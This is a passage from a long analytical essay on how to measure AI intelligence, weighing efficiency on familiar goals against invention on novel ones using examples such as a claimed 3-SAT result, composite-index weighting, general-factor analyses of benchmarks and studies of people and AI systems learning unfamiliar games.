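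3-SAT also requires separating the model's goal from the algorithm's. The model's goal was to find an algorithm that beats a certain limit, which was novel because no known method did that. The algorithm's goal is to answer the host's question, which was always possible by checking every guest list. The new algorithm does this in fewer steps, at least for enormous inputs, so it looks like a gain in efficiency if only that goal is considered.

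The rule for the closed bridge calls a goal novel whenever the agent has no workable practised method. It counts the local smoothing proof as a novel goal because, although proving theorems in general may be routine, no routine had reached this theorem. For 3-SAT the rule needs an amendment, which is that a practised method should count as workable only if it reaches the goal within the available resources. The amendment also covers the courier who looks for a shorter route. If the goal is to reach the customer in 15 minutes and the usual route takes 20, the courier needs a new method. One drawback of the amendment is that a bigger computer can make a novel goal familiar without the agent learning anything, because a search that was infeasible becomes feasible.

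### Proof, expert opinion and usefulness

Checking a proof by machine is the least disputable way to score an invention. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, however strange the argument looks. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider confirmed that it does for 3-SAT, although for a slightly weaker bound than the one in the paper.

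Counting proofs is another possible way to score invention. On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems out of about 4,000 that it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of these results came with complete Lean certificates and estimates that each result used very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the full cost per result was about 10.8 times as much (4,000 ÷ 372). Any score for invention should include failed attempts, because otherwise an agent could score well by making millions of guesses and reporting only the ones that worked.

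A count of proofs gives the same credit to a routine argument as to a profound one, and Lean would accept a proof copied from a journal as readily as an original one. A Lean certificate also can't show where an idea came from, so it couldn't settle the dispute that followed OpenAI's announcement of a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that the company had taken up the problem after learning what method Buckmaster and a colleague were using on a related one. OpenAI denied this, Scientific American reports.

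Mathematicians have a custom that would help experts judge how inventive each step of a result is. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, writes that authors must at minimum explain which steps required new ideas and which were already well known, and complains that OpenAI's preprints don't attribute ideas properly. Without such an explanation, experts have to reconstruct the history of the ideas themselves, as Yuen began to do.

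Expert judgement can recognise a small result that opens up a subject. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The disproof used constructions from number theory, and The Decoder quotes a mathematician who expects number theorists to look at other geometry problems as a result. But experts are slow, know some fields better than others, and are prone to hindsight bias. Two researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the 3-SAT announcement, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports another a month later. A judge who reads a simplified proof first may think the idea was easy and underrate whoever found the harder one.

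Some mathematicians would give more weight to understanding. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that answers are not the main purpose of academic mathematics, because people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to ask. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving academic credit for new and compelling "motivated explanations", much as mathematicians have for proofs. This would reward something that Lean can't detect, but it would measure a different achievement from invention, since an agent can invent a method and explain it badly.

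Usefulness is the measure that matters most to people outside the field, and the model's 3-SAT algorithm does terribly on it because it has produced no practical gain in efficiency. Szeider calculates that the version with the best bound tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. No computer could store such an input. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical 3-SAT programs already use.

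It is useful to theorists, however, because hundreds of papers assumed the hypothesis to argue that other problems are hard. A result can also become useful long after its discovery. Number theory had few practical applications until the 1970s, when cryptographers began using large primes to protect messages. And a useful result needn't be inventive, since a trivial change to a delivery firm's software may save more fuel than a brilliant theorem.

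### General relativity from the books of 1911

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis suggested testing invention on a discovery that people have already made. Researchers would train a language model only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (张, 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, relaying a report in *Nature*). In another version, the cutoff is 1901 and the targets are Einstein's 1905 papers (程, 2026, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*).

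The idea makes good use of Boden's distinction, because the theory would be new to the model but not to the examiners. They could compare the model's theory with the real one and check, for example, whether it accounts for the small part of Mercury's orbital motion that Newton's theory doesn't explain. Success would be strong evidence of abduction, which Zahavy thinks language models can't do.

The choice of year affects how much a model would have to invent. By 1911 Einstein had published the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and mathematicians had developed the geometry that general relativity needed. A model with that knowledge would start with much of the work done. In the 1901 version, the model would also lack special relativity, so it would have to invent more.

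Early attempts have mostly failed. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900, then described to it experiments that led to modern physics and the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it usually just imitated the language of old physics books. Describing the lift thought experiment also gave away part of the answer. Another group, led by Nick Levine, found that its model with a 1930 training cutoff could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because libraries and scanners don't always date documents correctly and some later text had got into the training data.

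A failure would be hard to interpret even if every text were dated correctly. Far less text survives from before 1911 than a leading model now trains on, so the model might fail because it had read too little. A success would be only one result, and luck or hints in the prompts could have contributed to it. There have been only a few discoveries on this scale, and almost every scientist who ever lived would fail the test, so it can't rank ordinary agents.

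Invented worlds would avoid some of these problems, because an examiner can produce as many as needed and no existing text describes them. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues did something similar when they gave a model data on many simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's laws. 张 reports that the model produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. An examiner can give partial credit on such a test, for instance for a law that holds in half of the systems. But the examiner has to write the laws first, so the test can only measure whether an agent finds a kind of law that someone has already thought of.

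## Can efficiency and invention be combined in one number?

The two-part account defines intelligence as efficiency on familiar goals plus invention on novel ones. If "plus" only means that both count, the definition needs nothing more. But anyone who wants to rank agents by overall intelligence has to add the two quantities, which requires a common unit and a weight for each, and the definition doesn't provide them.

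Suppose testers score two systems from 0 to 100 on efficiency with familiar goals and on invention with novel ones. System A gets 90 for efficiency and 30 for invention, while system B gets 50 and 60.

| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal weights** | 60 | 55 |
| **0.4 for familiar, 0.6 for novel** | 54 | 56 |
| **Geometric mean** | 52 | 55 |

The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two scores multiplied together, favours balanced results. With an ordinary weighted average, A scores higher if familiar goals count for more than 3/7 (about 43%) of the total, and B scores higher if they count for less. The definition gives no reason to choose a weight above or below 3/7.

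In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) argues that equal weights, which may look neutral, make a strong claim that all abilities matter equally. Reynolds would base the weights partly on each ability's loading on g in people. Reynolds also objects that a system with no long-term memory loses too little under equal weights. But Reynolds's illustrative weights cut memory storage from 10% to 7% and raise GPT-5's total across Hendrycks and colleagues' ten areas from 57% to 64%.

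### Parcels and ideas

Efficiency might be measured in parcels an hour and invention in the number of problems solved, so the two need a common scale before they can be combined. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indexes of countries' performance, includes the rule "Avoid adding up apples and oranges" and lists several ways to convert measurements to a common scale, each with drawbacks. The min–max method sets the worst result in the group to 0 and the best to 100, and places the others proportionally in between.

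If A and B are the only systems, min–max scaling gives A 100 for familiar goals and 0 for novel ones, and gives B the reverse, so they tie. Suppose a third system is added, with original scores of 0 for familiar goals and 60 for novel ones. B's 50 for familiar goals is now more than halfway up the range, and B leads A by 78 to 50. If the third system has 50 and 100 instead, A leads B by 50 to 21. The order of A and B therefore depends on which other system is in the group. A fixed scale avoids this, but someone has to decide what performance should score 100.

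Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, examine a harder version of the problem, in which the dimensions of a concept have different types of scale. Efficiency has a true zero, so one courier can be twice as efficient as another, but invention may allow only a ranking. Suppose one courier delivers 30 parcels an hour and is a "fair" inventor, while another delivers 20 and is a "good" one. If we count fair as 2 and good as 4 and multiply, the second courier leads by 80 to 60. If we count fair as 3 and good as 4, the first leads by 90 to 80. Both sets of numbers fit the ranking, which only places good above fair, so the ranking can't determine which courier scores higher overall.

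We could "dumb down" efficiency, in Hedden and Nebel's phrase, by turning it into a ranking too. A courier who delivers 60 parcels an hour would then get the same credit for beating one who delivers 10 as for beating one who delivers 59. Or we could "smart up" invention, for example by counting how many rivals each agent beats, but this adds information the judges didn't give.

A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya seems to rule out any good method of combining efficiency and invention. Suppose a method must rank every pair of agents, whatever their scores, and must prefer an agent that is better on every dimension. Suppose also that neither tiny changes in the scores nor arbitrary choices, such as which numbers stand for "fair" and "good", can overturn its rankings. With a few more technical conditions, one group of dimensions decides every ranking, so either efficiency or invention wouldn't count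 at all. Hedden and Nebel think the theorem relies on too narrow a view of measurement, and that overall comparisons are still possible. However, they don't propose a particular method and doubt that one method would suit every concept.

### Which resource?

The score for familiar goals may itself have to combine several resources. Suppose systems C and D each process 1,200 invoices correctly.

| Resource | C uses | D uses | More efficient |
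|---|---|---|---|
| **Time** | 2 hours | 6 hours | C (600 invoices an hour against 200) |
| **Money** | $60 | $20 | D (60 a dollar against 20) |
| **Energy** | 12 kWh | 8 kWh | D (150 a kWh against 100) |
| **Training data** | 5,000 examples | 100,000 examples | C (0.24 an example against 0.012) |

We could give the better system 100 for each resource, score the other in proportion, and average the results. C would then lead D by 75 to 60. But a company that buys a finished system may not care how much data its developer used. If we leave out training data, D leads by 78 to 67. So the efficiency ranking depends on how we weight the resources, even before we add invention. Hanson's production function would keep the resources separate, but it wouldn't produce a single number.

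### How much should a weakness count?

An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness. The noughts and crosses program that looks up its moves might get 100 for efficiency and 0 for invention, which averages 50, only slightly below B. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, gives it 0, which fits the intuition that it isn't intelligent. This removes an awkward case for the two-part account, but a newly built system that hasn't practised anything would also get 0, however inventive it was.

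Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing one rule by using a whole family of averages:

average = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in n areas. When the exponent p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, weak areas count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which weak areas lower even more. Fourati's final score is the average of the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, or equivalently the area under the curve of results divided by the width of the range. The table shows the method applied to A and B, along with Fourati's results for GPT-4 and GPT-5 on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten areas.

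| Exponent p | A | B | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 60 | 55 | 27 | 58 |
| **0.5** | 56 | 55 | 16 | 50 |
| **0** | 52 | 55 | 0 | 16 |
| **−0.5** | 48 | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| **−1** | 45 | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| **Final score** | 52 | 55 | 7 | 24 |

B's score barely changes because its two halves are nearly equal, while GPT-5's falls sharply because it scored zero on storing long-term memories. (Fourati's starting figure of 58 is one point higher than the sum of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten scores.) Fourati also imagines an otherwise identical successor that scores 30% on storing memories. Its ordinary average would be only 3 points higher, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

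The geometric mean of any list that includes a zero is zero. Fourati gets 16% by replacing the zero with a millionth of full marks. With a billionth the result would be about 8%, and with a thousandth about 31%, so the figure depends heavily on an arbitrary choice.

As evidence for the method, Fourati notes that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, about 10% to 18% depending on the version of the model, are much closer to its score of 24% than to 58%. But the percentages come from different tests, and ARC-AGI-2 scores depend on how hard its designers made the puzzles, so the similarity could easily be a coincidence.

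Fourati also applies the method to 17 benchmarks from late 2025. Gemini 3 Pro comes first at every exponent, but the order of two other models depends on the exponent. From the scores Fourati lists, GPT-5.1 has a higher ordinary average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 to 56.5), but Claude has a higher harmonic mean (16.8 to 10.8). Most of that second gap comes from a set of difficult math contest problems, on which Claude scored 1.6% and GPT-5.1 scored 1.0%. If Claude had also scored 1.0%, its harmonic mean would have been 12.3, so a rule that is strict about weaknesses can turn a trivial difference near zero into a large one overall.

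Fourati accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence, and recommends publishing the ordinary average alongside the stricter scores.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any single scale of general intelligence is arbitrary. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general if it covers a wider range of both. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and no privileged way to sort them into types or decide how much each type matters. If one person builds a formula for general intelligence, another can build one that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think crystallised and fluid ability, which roughly resemble efficiency on familiar goals and invention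 on novel ones, are too different to weigh against each other without an arbitrary choice.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to make the problem more obvious. A person who is excellent at one mental task is usually at least passable at related ones, but an AI system can combine strengths and weaknesses in ways people rarely do. They call this "strange intelligence". For example, in the data Fourati used, GPT-5.1 scored 94% on a mathematics competition and 3.5% on a test of understanding computer screens.

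Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a mistake no person would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, does not show that a system lacks general intelligence. It might if intelligence were a single quantity, but people fall for optical illusions and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are equally wary of impressive results. An IQ score may indicate broader abilities in people, but only because those abilities tend to go together in people, and they may not in a machine.

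A single number leaves out less when the abilities it combines are closely correlated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assigns each model one capability number and finds that it predicts benchmark scores well, although some models are better in one field and worse in another. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, cites Krakauer's preliminary analysis of four benchmarks. One component accounted for 92% of the variation between models in 2023 and 2024, but only 64% after models that reason at length before answering appeared. Four benchmarks are too few to establish a second factor, but a number that summarised models well in 2024 may summarise later models less well. Benchmark scores usually leave out cost, so these results don't show how closely efficiency and invention are correlated.

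Some comparisons are meaningful even though the weights are arbitrary. "Healthy" also combines several dimensions, such as the condition of the heart and joints, with no official way to weigh them. D'Ambrosio and Hedden suggest in *Multidimensional Adjectives* that when several ways of combining the dimensions are acceptable, a comparison such as "healthier than" is vague. It may be unclear whether a runner with bad knees is healthier than an office worker with high blood pressure, but either is clearly healthier than someone with pneumonia and two broken legs. Similarly, there may be no definite answer about A and B even though other pairs are easy to rank.

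### Ranking without a total

A partial ordering ranks one agent above another only if the first scores at least as high on both efficiency and invention and higher on at least one. A system that scored 95 and 70 would rank above both A and B, but A and B would not be ranked relative to each other. Sunehag's rule for comparing systems at every level of computation works the same way.

*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, has an example much like A and B. Alice and Beth have each moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies the map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth is better at driving anywhere else. A partial ordering does not rank either above the other, though the same page treats it as easy to say that humans are more general than fruit flies, even without a formula for generality.

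D'Ambrosio and Hedden warn that this rule leaves many pairs unranked. If two agents' scores are independent and never tie, one agent beats the other on both of two dimensions half the time, but on all of ten dimensions only once in 512 pairs. Real abilities are correlated, so more pairs can be ranked. GPT-5, for instance, ranks above GPT-4 on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten areas without any weights. People can also rank more pairs if they agree on a range of weights. If they agree that familiar goals should count for between 50% and 70%, A ranks above B because it leads at every weight in that range.

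A partial ordering can't rank two models by ARC-AGI-3 scores from different setups. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) proves that comparisons in such orderings are well defined only among measurements made in the same context.

Another option is to publish a profile instead of a total. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates AI systems' capabilities on eight dimensions. The systems differed in overall level, but their profiles had similar shapes, with language and factual memory among the strongest dimensions and planning actions and tracking unseen objects among the weakest. The shortest profile for the two-part account would be two scores, one for efficiency in using a named resource and one for invention.

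Each score in a profile can still hide large changes on individual tasks. As Reynolds points out, if a system improves by 20 points on half of its tasks and gets worse by 20 on the rest, its average doesn't change. Similarly, when researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions, a model's average typically moved by about 0.7 points, while its scores on individual questions moved by about 6.8.

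For a practical decision, the weights can come from the purpose. A delivery firm whose jobs are 95% routine might weight familiar goals at 0.95, so that A leads B by 87 to 50.5. A research laboratory might weight them at 0.2, and then B leads by 58 to 42. Some purposes also need a minimum standard for each part. Reynolds imagines a law firm that accepts defects in at most 3% of AI-drafted research memos after a lawyer has reviewed them. In the firm's trial, 1 of 200 memos on termination clauses was defective, compared with 18 of 200 on reasonable notice. If the firm needed ten termination memos for every notice memo, the overall defect rate would be about 1.3%, which is within the limit. The firm should still use the system only for termination clauses, because 9% of the notice memos were defective.

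A score weighted this way measures how well a system suits a particular job. If the delivery firm lost its routine contracts and took only jobs involving beehives or closed bridges, B would overtake A, although neither system's intelligence would have changed.

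## What evidence would separate the accounts?

A firm can pick weights to decide which system to buy, but that doesn't decide which definition of intelligence is better. Evidence can show whether the quantity defined is stable, measurable, and useful for prediction, though it can't prove a definition true. An adult's shoe size, for example, is stable and easy to measure but predicts little else about them.

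*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded the questions in six benchmarks. The models stayed in roughly the same order, although the results suggested that the original scores overstated what they could do. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) varied the mix of questions by simulating 1,000-question tests under four sampling rules, and some pairs of models swapped places in the ranking. A benchmark-based definition is therefore more sensitive to which questions are chosen than to how they are worded.

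### What each account predicts

A definition alone predicts nothing. The table shows what we should expect to find if each account is a useful way to describe agents.

| | Two-part account | General factor | Legg and Hutter's formula | Benchmark-based definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Do agents that are efficient at familiar goals also succeed at novel ones?** | Often, with many exceptions | Usually | No prediction | No prediction |
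| **Does practice change that correlation?** | Yes, it weakens as a task becomes familiar | Only a little | No prediction | No prediction |
| **Do benchmark scores predict success on unseen tasks?** | Mainly if the benchmark was novel to the agent | Yes, if the tests are varied | Yes, if the tests cover many environments | Yes, or the score has little use |
| **Does removing resource limits change rankings?** | Yes, often | Rarely | Yes for experience, but the cost of computation never counts | It depends on the test's rules |

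The first two questions separate the two-part account from the theory of a general factor. If efficiency and invention always rose and fell together, measuring both would be unnecessary. The last question separates the two-part account from Legg and Hutter's formula if the resource is computation.

### Do AI models have a general factor?

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, treated AI models like people taking a set of mental tests. They took 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed close variants, which left 591. They compared these models' scores on 12 tests, including school mathematics, history, law and health.

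All the correlations were positive, and they averaged 0.73, while the usual average for people is 0.45 to 0.50. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

Ilić and Gignac expected four narrower abilities beneath the general factor, including fluid reasoning. They found only one, which combined knowledge with reading and writing. But their three tests of fluid reasoning were poorly suited to detecting it. Two consisted of mathematics questions, and the third required models to predict the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, such as a woman trying to wash a dog that keeps running away. A model could have trained on similar questions for all three tests. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge this weakness and leave open whether their factor represents intelligence or achievement.

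*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) examines how the factor changed over time. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, but 58% of the scores are missing. The main analysis therefore uses the 19 models with results on all five core benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. In a principal component analysis, the first component (the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation) accounted for 90% of the variation.

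Part of that 90% reflects differences in release date. Newer models are better at almost everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate if the sample includes both old and new models. Krakauer estimated how fast scores on each benchmark rose with release date, subtracted that trend, and repeated the analysis. The first component's share fell to 77%.

Krakauer also analysed each period separately, using four of the benchmarks.

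| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| **February 2019 to February 2023** | 3 | 79% |
| **March 2023 to March 2024** | 8 | 92% |
| **April to September 2024** | 7 | 80% |
| **September 2024 to 2025** | 4 | 64% |

The rise and fall in the paper's title is less certain than it looks, because the first figure comes from three models and the last from four. The middle periods are more informative because each includes seven models. When Krakauer added the science benchmark, the share fell from 92% to 77% between these periods. The proposed explanation is that developers had all been building bigger models and using more data, and then began to specialise.

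Krakauer checked for a second factor by comparing the components of the real scores with those from 10,000 random shuffles of the scores. In every analysis that had enough models to test, the first component was stronger than chance and the second was not.

After removing the first component, Krakauer found two clusters in what remained. One contained competition mathematics and advanced science, and the other contained school mathematics and programming. The first looks a little like novel problems and the second like familiar ones, but Krakauer had no record of which tasks each model had been trained on.

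Most of the remaining correlations were negative, which Krakauer interprets as trade-offs between abilities. But much of this pattern follows mathematically from removing the first component. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to that component, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and a model above zero on one benchmark has to be below zero on another. The average correlation should therefore be about −1 ÷ (5 − 1) = −0.25 even if no ability comes at another's expense, which is close to Krakauer's average of −0.24.

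Other researchers have also found a strong first factor or component. It accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and for nearly 80% in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). The methods differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that instead produced separate but correlated factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

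*Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reports that one component accounted for 75% of the variation on eight tests of how well models handle Danish. The paper calls this component a "general factor of Danoliteracy", but a factor derived this way is general only across the abilities that the tests measure.

### Why might models' scores rise together?

Training a larger model on more text might improve its performance in law, algebra and Danish without giving it any single ability that all three depend on. Similarly, big supermarkets stock more kinds of cheese and more kinds of light bulb than small ones, so the two counts would correlate strongly across a hundred supermarkets, although cheese has nothing to do with light bulbs.

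In Ilić and Gignac's data, model size correlated with the general factor at 0.54, with the steepest gains below about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). If size were the only thing two tests had in common, and each correlated with it at 0.54, the tests would correlate with each other at only 0.54 × 0.54 = 0.29. The actual average was 0.73, so size explains only part of the correlation between tests. The amount and quality of training data probably explain some of the rest. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, the main components rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation within each family of models.

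Shared training data could also make benchmark scores rise together. Most language models are trained on overlapping collections of internet text, so a model trained on more of that text will do better on questions about many subjects. Developers also train with well-known benchmarks in mind. A company that works hard on one is likely to work hard on the others, which will raise its scores on all of them.

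A separate problem is that many of the models on Hugging Face are modified copies of a few originals, so a sample of 591 may contain far fewer than 591 independent cases. Ilić and Gignac removed 85% of their models partly to reduce this problem, and the results hardly changed between their strictest sample and two larger ones. But their last filtering step compared models' names and sizes, which can't reliably identify two models derived from the same original.

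The factor could still be intelligence. A supporter of the general factor could reply that size helps a model the way a large working memory helps a person, and that finding the cause of a general ability doesn't make it less general. The reply is reasonable, but it needs evidence that the factor predicts success on tasks that the shared training data doesn't cover.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, come closer to testing this. They rated 16,108 questions on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of a field, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. They then estimated the level of each demand that a model can meet. In their illustration, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 attempts a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system's average ability is higher than the task's average demand,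 but it should fail because the task demands 4 of the second ability and the system has only 2.

In tests with 15 language models, these ratings predicted success on individual questions better than the alternatives tested, especially for new tasks and benchmarks. Knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size, whereas reasoning scores were higher in models that reason at length before answering. If different changes improve different abilities, a single total won't show which abilities improved. This favours a profile of abilities over one number, though the profile need not divide intelligence into efficiency on familiar goals and invention on novel ones.

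### What happens when every model practises?

Ackerman's experiments suggested that practice can weaken the correlation between general ability and performance, but an experiment with AI models seems at first to suggest the opposite.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks. They first tested each model as it was. Then, for each benchmark, they gave a fresh copy of the original model extra training on practice questions from that benchmark and tested it again. This made 61 × 24 = 1,464 separately trained versions.

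Before the extra training, two benchmarks ranked a typical pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time (an average Kendall's tau rank correlation of 0.52). Afterwards, they agreed about 88% of the time (0.76). The first component's share of the variation rose from 70% to 86%.

Zhang and colleagues think much of the original disagreement came from unequal preparation. One model might have trained on many questions like those on a medical test, while another trained on more questions like those on a grammar test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) had already argued that such differences may explain why one family of models appears better than another. If so, a raw benchmark score mixes ability with familiarity, as we would expect from the two-part account.

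The stronger agreement after practice is harder to reconcile with the two-part account, because it suggests that one main factor determines how well models do once a task is familiar. But the experiment differs from Ackerman's in two ways. Ackerman compared performance on a practised task with scores on separate reasoning tests, whereas these models had practised for every test compared. The benchmarks also mostly measured accuracy, not how much time or computation each correct answer took. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether efficient models are also inventive.

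Zhang and colleagues measured how well models predicted ordinary text from 2025, which the models could not have seen in training. This measure predicted the rankings after practice quite well for models that had not been trained to follow instructions (tau of 0.78), but less well for models that had (0.51).

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found an even larger effect of familiarity in mathematics. On published scores, versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with extra mathematical training beat the original by 27 percentage points on average. The gap almost disappeared after Wang and Heckel gave every version, including the original, the same practice. Each model first trained on a single question with a known answer. It then attempted the test questions many times without seeing the answers, and the training rewarded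 attempts that matched its most common answer.

To check whether practising on test questions amounts to cheating, even without the answers, Wang and Heckel let models practise on half of the questions in one benchmark. The models then scored nearly the same on that half as on the other. One model trained on a stronger model's output also kept its lead after all the models had practised, so familiarity doesn't explain every difference in scores.

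### People and machines in unfamiliar games

Because practice makes tasks familiar, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues studied novel ones by having 300 people play simple video games they hadn't seen before (*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, 2021). Each person played six of the 90 games, so 20 people attempted each game. MIT's list of publications includes what appears to be the journal version, *Human-level learning of complex novel tasks as theory-based modelling, exploration and planning*, which came out in May 2026.

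The players knew which keyboard keys they could press but had to work out the rules and the goal. Every object was a plain coloured block, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster by its shape, and the colours changed from person to person. The researchers excluded results from anyone who said they had played a game before. Each game had four to six levels, with the same rules but different layouts.

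They compared the players with three AI systems. Two of them, DDQN and Rainbow, used deep reinforcement learning, which gradually adjusts a neural network to earn more reward. The third, EMPA, worked out a set of rules that could explain what it had seen, deliberately touched objects whose effects it didn't know, and planned its moves by simulating the game. The score combined progress with speed:

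learning efficiency = (levels completed ÷ levels in the game) × (levels completed ÷ steps taken)

A player who finishes all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 0.005 = 0.005. A player who finishes four levels in 500 steps scores 0.8 × 0.008 = 0.0064. The second player scores higher without finishing the game, so even this simple formula depends on a judgement about how much speed should count.

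EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of the human level on 79 of the 90 games, and it beat people on about two-thirds of them. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game called Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA and the median human finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps. DDQN needed 250,000 steps for the first two levels and hadn't solved the rest after a million.

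EMPA had a large head start. Its designers gave it a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, and it described possible rules in the same language that programmers had used to write the games. Even with only ten kinds of object, that language allows more than 10³⁷ different games, so EMPA still had a lot to learn. But in Chollet's terms its priors were high, and it might do badly in a world whose rules that language couldn't express. People also had a head start, but theirs came from years of handling objects and, for many, playing other games.

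Deep reinforcement learning has surpassed human experts at many classic video games, given enough practice. People win easily when practice is limited to a few minutes, but the machine may win after hundreds of hours. This supports the two-part account's prediction that resource limits change rankings, but it doesn't count against Legg and Hutter's definition, because a slow learner misses rewards under their formula too. To separate the two accounts, researchers would need to vary computation while keeping experience the same.

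Newer systems don't need a built-in language of game rules to learn quickly. *From Interaction to Abstraction* compared how people and AI systems learn new games. The systems were reinforcement learners, agents that build explicit models of a game, and a large reasoning model, which is a language model that works through a problem before it acts. The reasoning model's behaviour was the closest to people's. Its internal activity also predicted activity in relevant parts of the players' brains about ten times as well as the alternatives did. Behaving like people isn't the same as performing as well as they do, but the near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 scores of late 2026 suggest that the best models can now do both.

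Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also studied beginners in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*. They point out that research on games has often focused on expert play, while in daily life people keep facing decisions they have never thought about before. Testing the two-part account requires results from the same agents as beginners and as experts, so studying only one stage is not enough.

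### A study that could decide

The best way to match familiar and novel tasks for difficulty is to use the same tasks for both. Suppose researchers write 20 new kinds of task, including games, office procedures and design problems. One agent practises ten of them, chosen at random, and another agent practises the other ten. Both are then tested on all 20. Each task is familiar to about half the agents and novel to the rest, so apart from the effect of practice, the familiar tasks are no easier on average than the novel ones.

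AI systems allow a better comparison because researchers can copy them. One copy of a model could practise the first ten tasks and another copy the second ten. Researchers could then compare how the same model does on each task with and without practice. Nobody can do this with a person, who can't forget a puzzle after solving it. If a developer doesn't allow extra training, researchers could use the scales from Zhou and colleagues to pair questions that make similar demands on reasoning and knowledge but differ in how unusual they are.

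Each agent would attempt the tasks under several action limits, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000, with both a low and a high limit on computation. On familiar tasks, the researchers would record how much the agent achieved for the resources it used. On novel tasks, they would record whether it reached the goal, and experts who didn't know which agent they were judging would compare its method with what it had practised.

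The researchers would then compare a one-factor model of the scores with a two-factor model. Suppose every task has a loading of 0.8. With one factor, any two tasks should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, whether they are familiar or novel. With two factors that correlate at 0.5, two tasks of the same kind should also correlate at 0.64, but a familiar task and a novel one should correlate at only 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. With 100 independent agents, the typical error in a correlation of that size is about 0.09, so the difference would be clear. If the two factors correlated at 0.9, a familiar task and a novel one should correlate at 0.58 instead of 0.32, and the study would need many more agents to distinguish that from 0.64.

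A model with more factors will usually fit the scores somewhat better, so a better fit isn't enough to choose between the accounts. The deciding test should be work that didn't exist when the researchers wrote the tasks. Six months later, the same agents could do a mixture of routine and unusual jobs for real organisations. The researchers would publish each account's predictions beforehand and see which came closest to the results.

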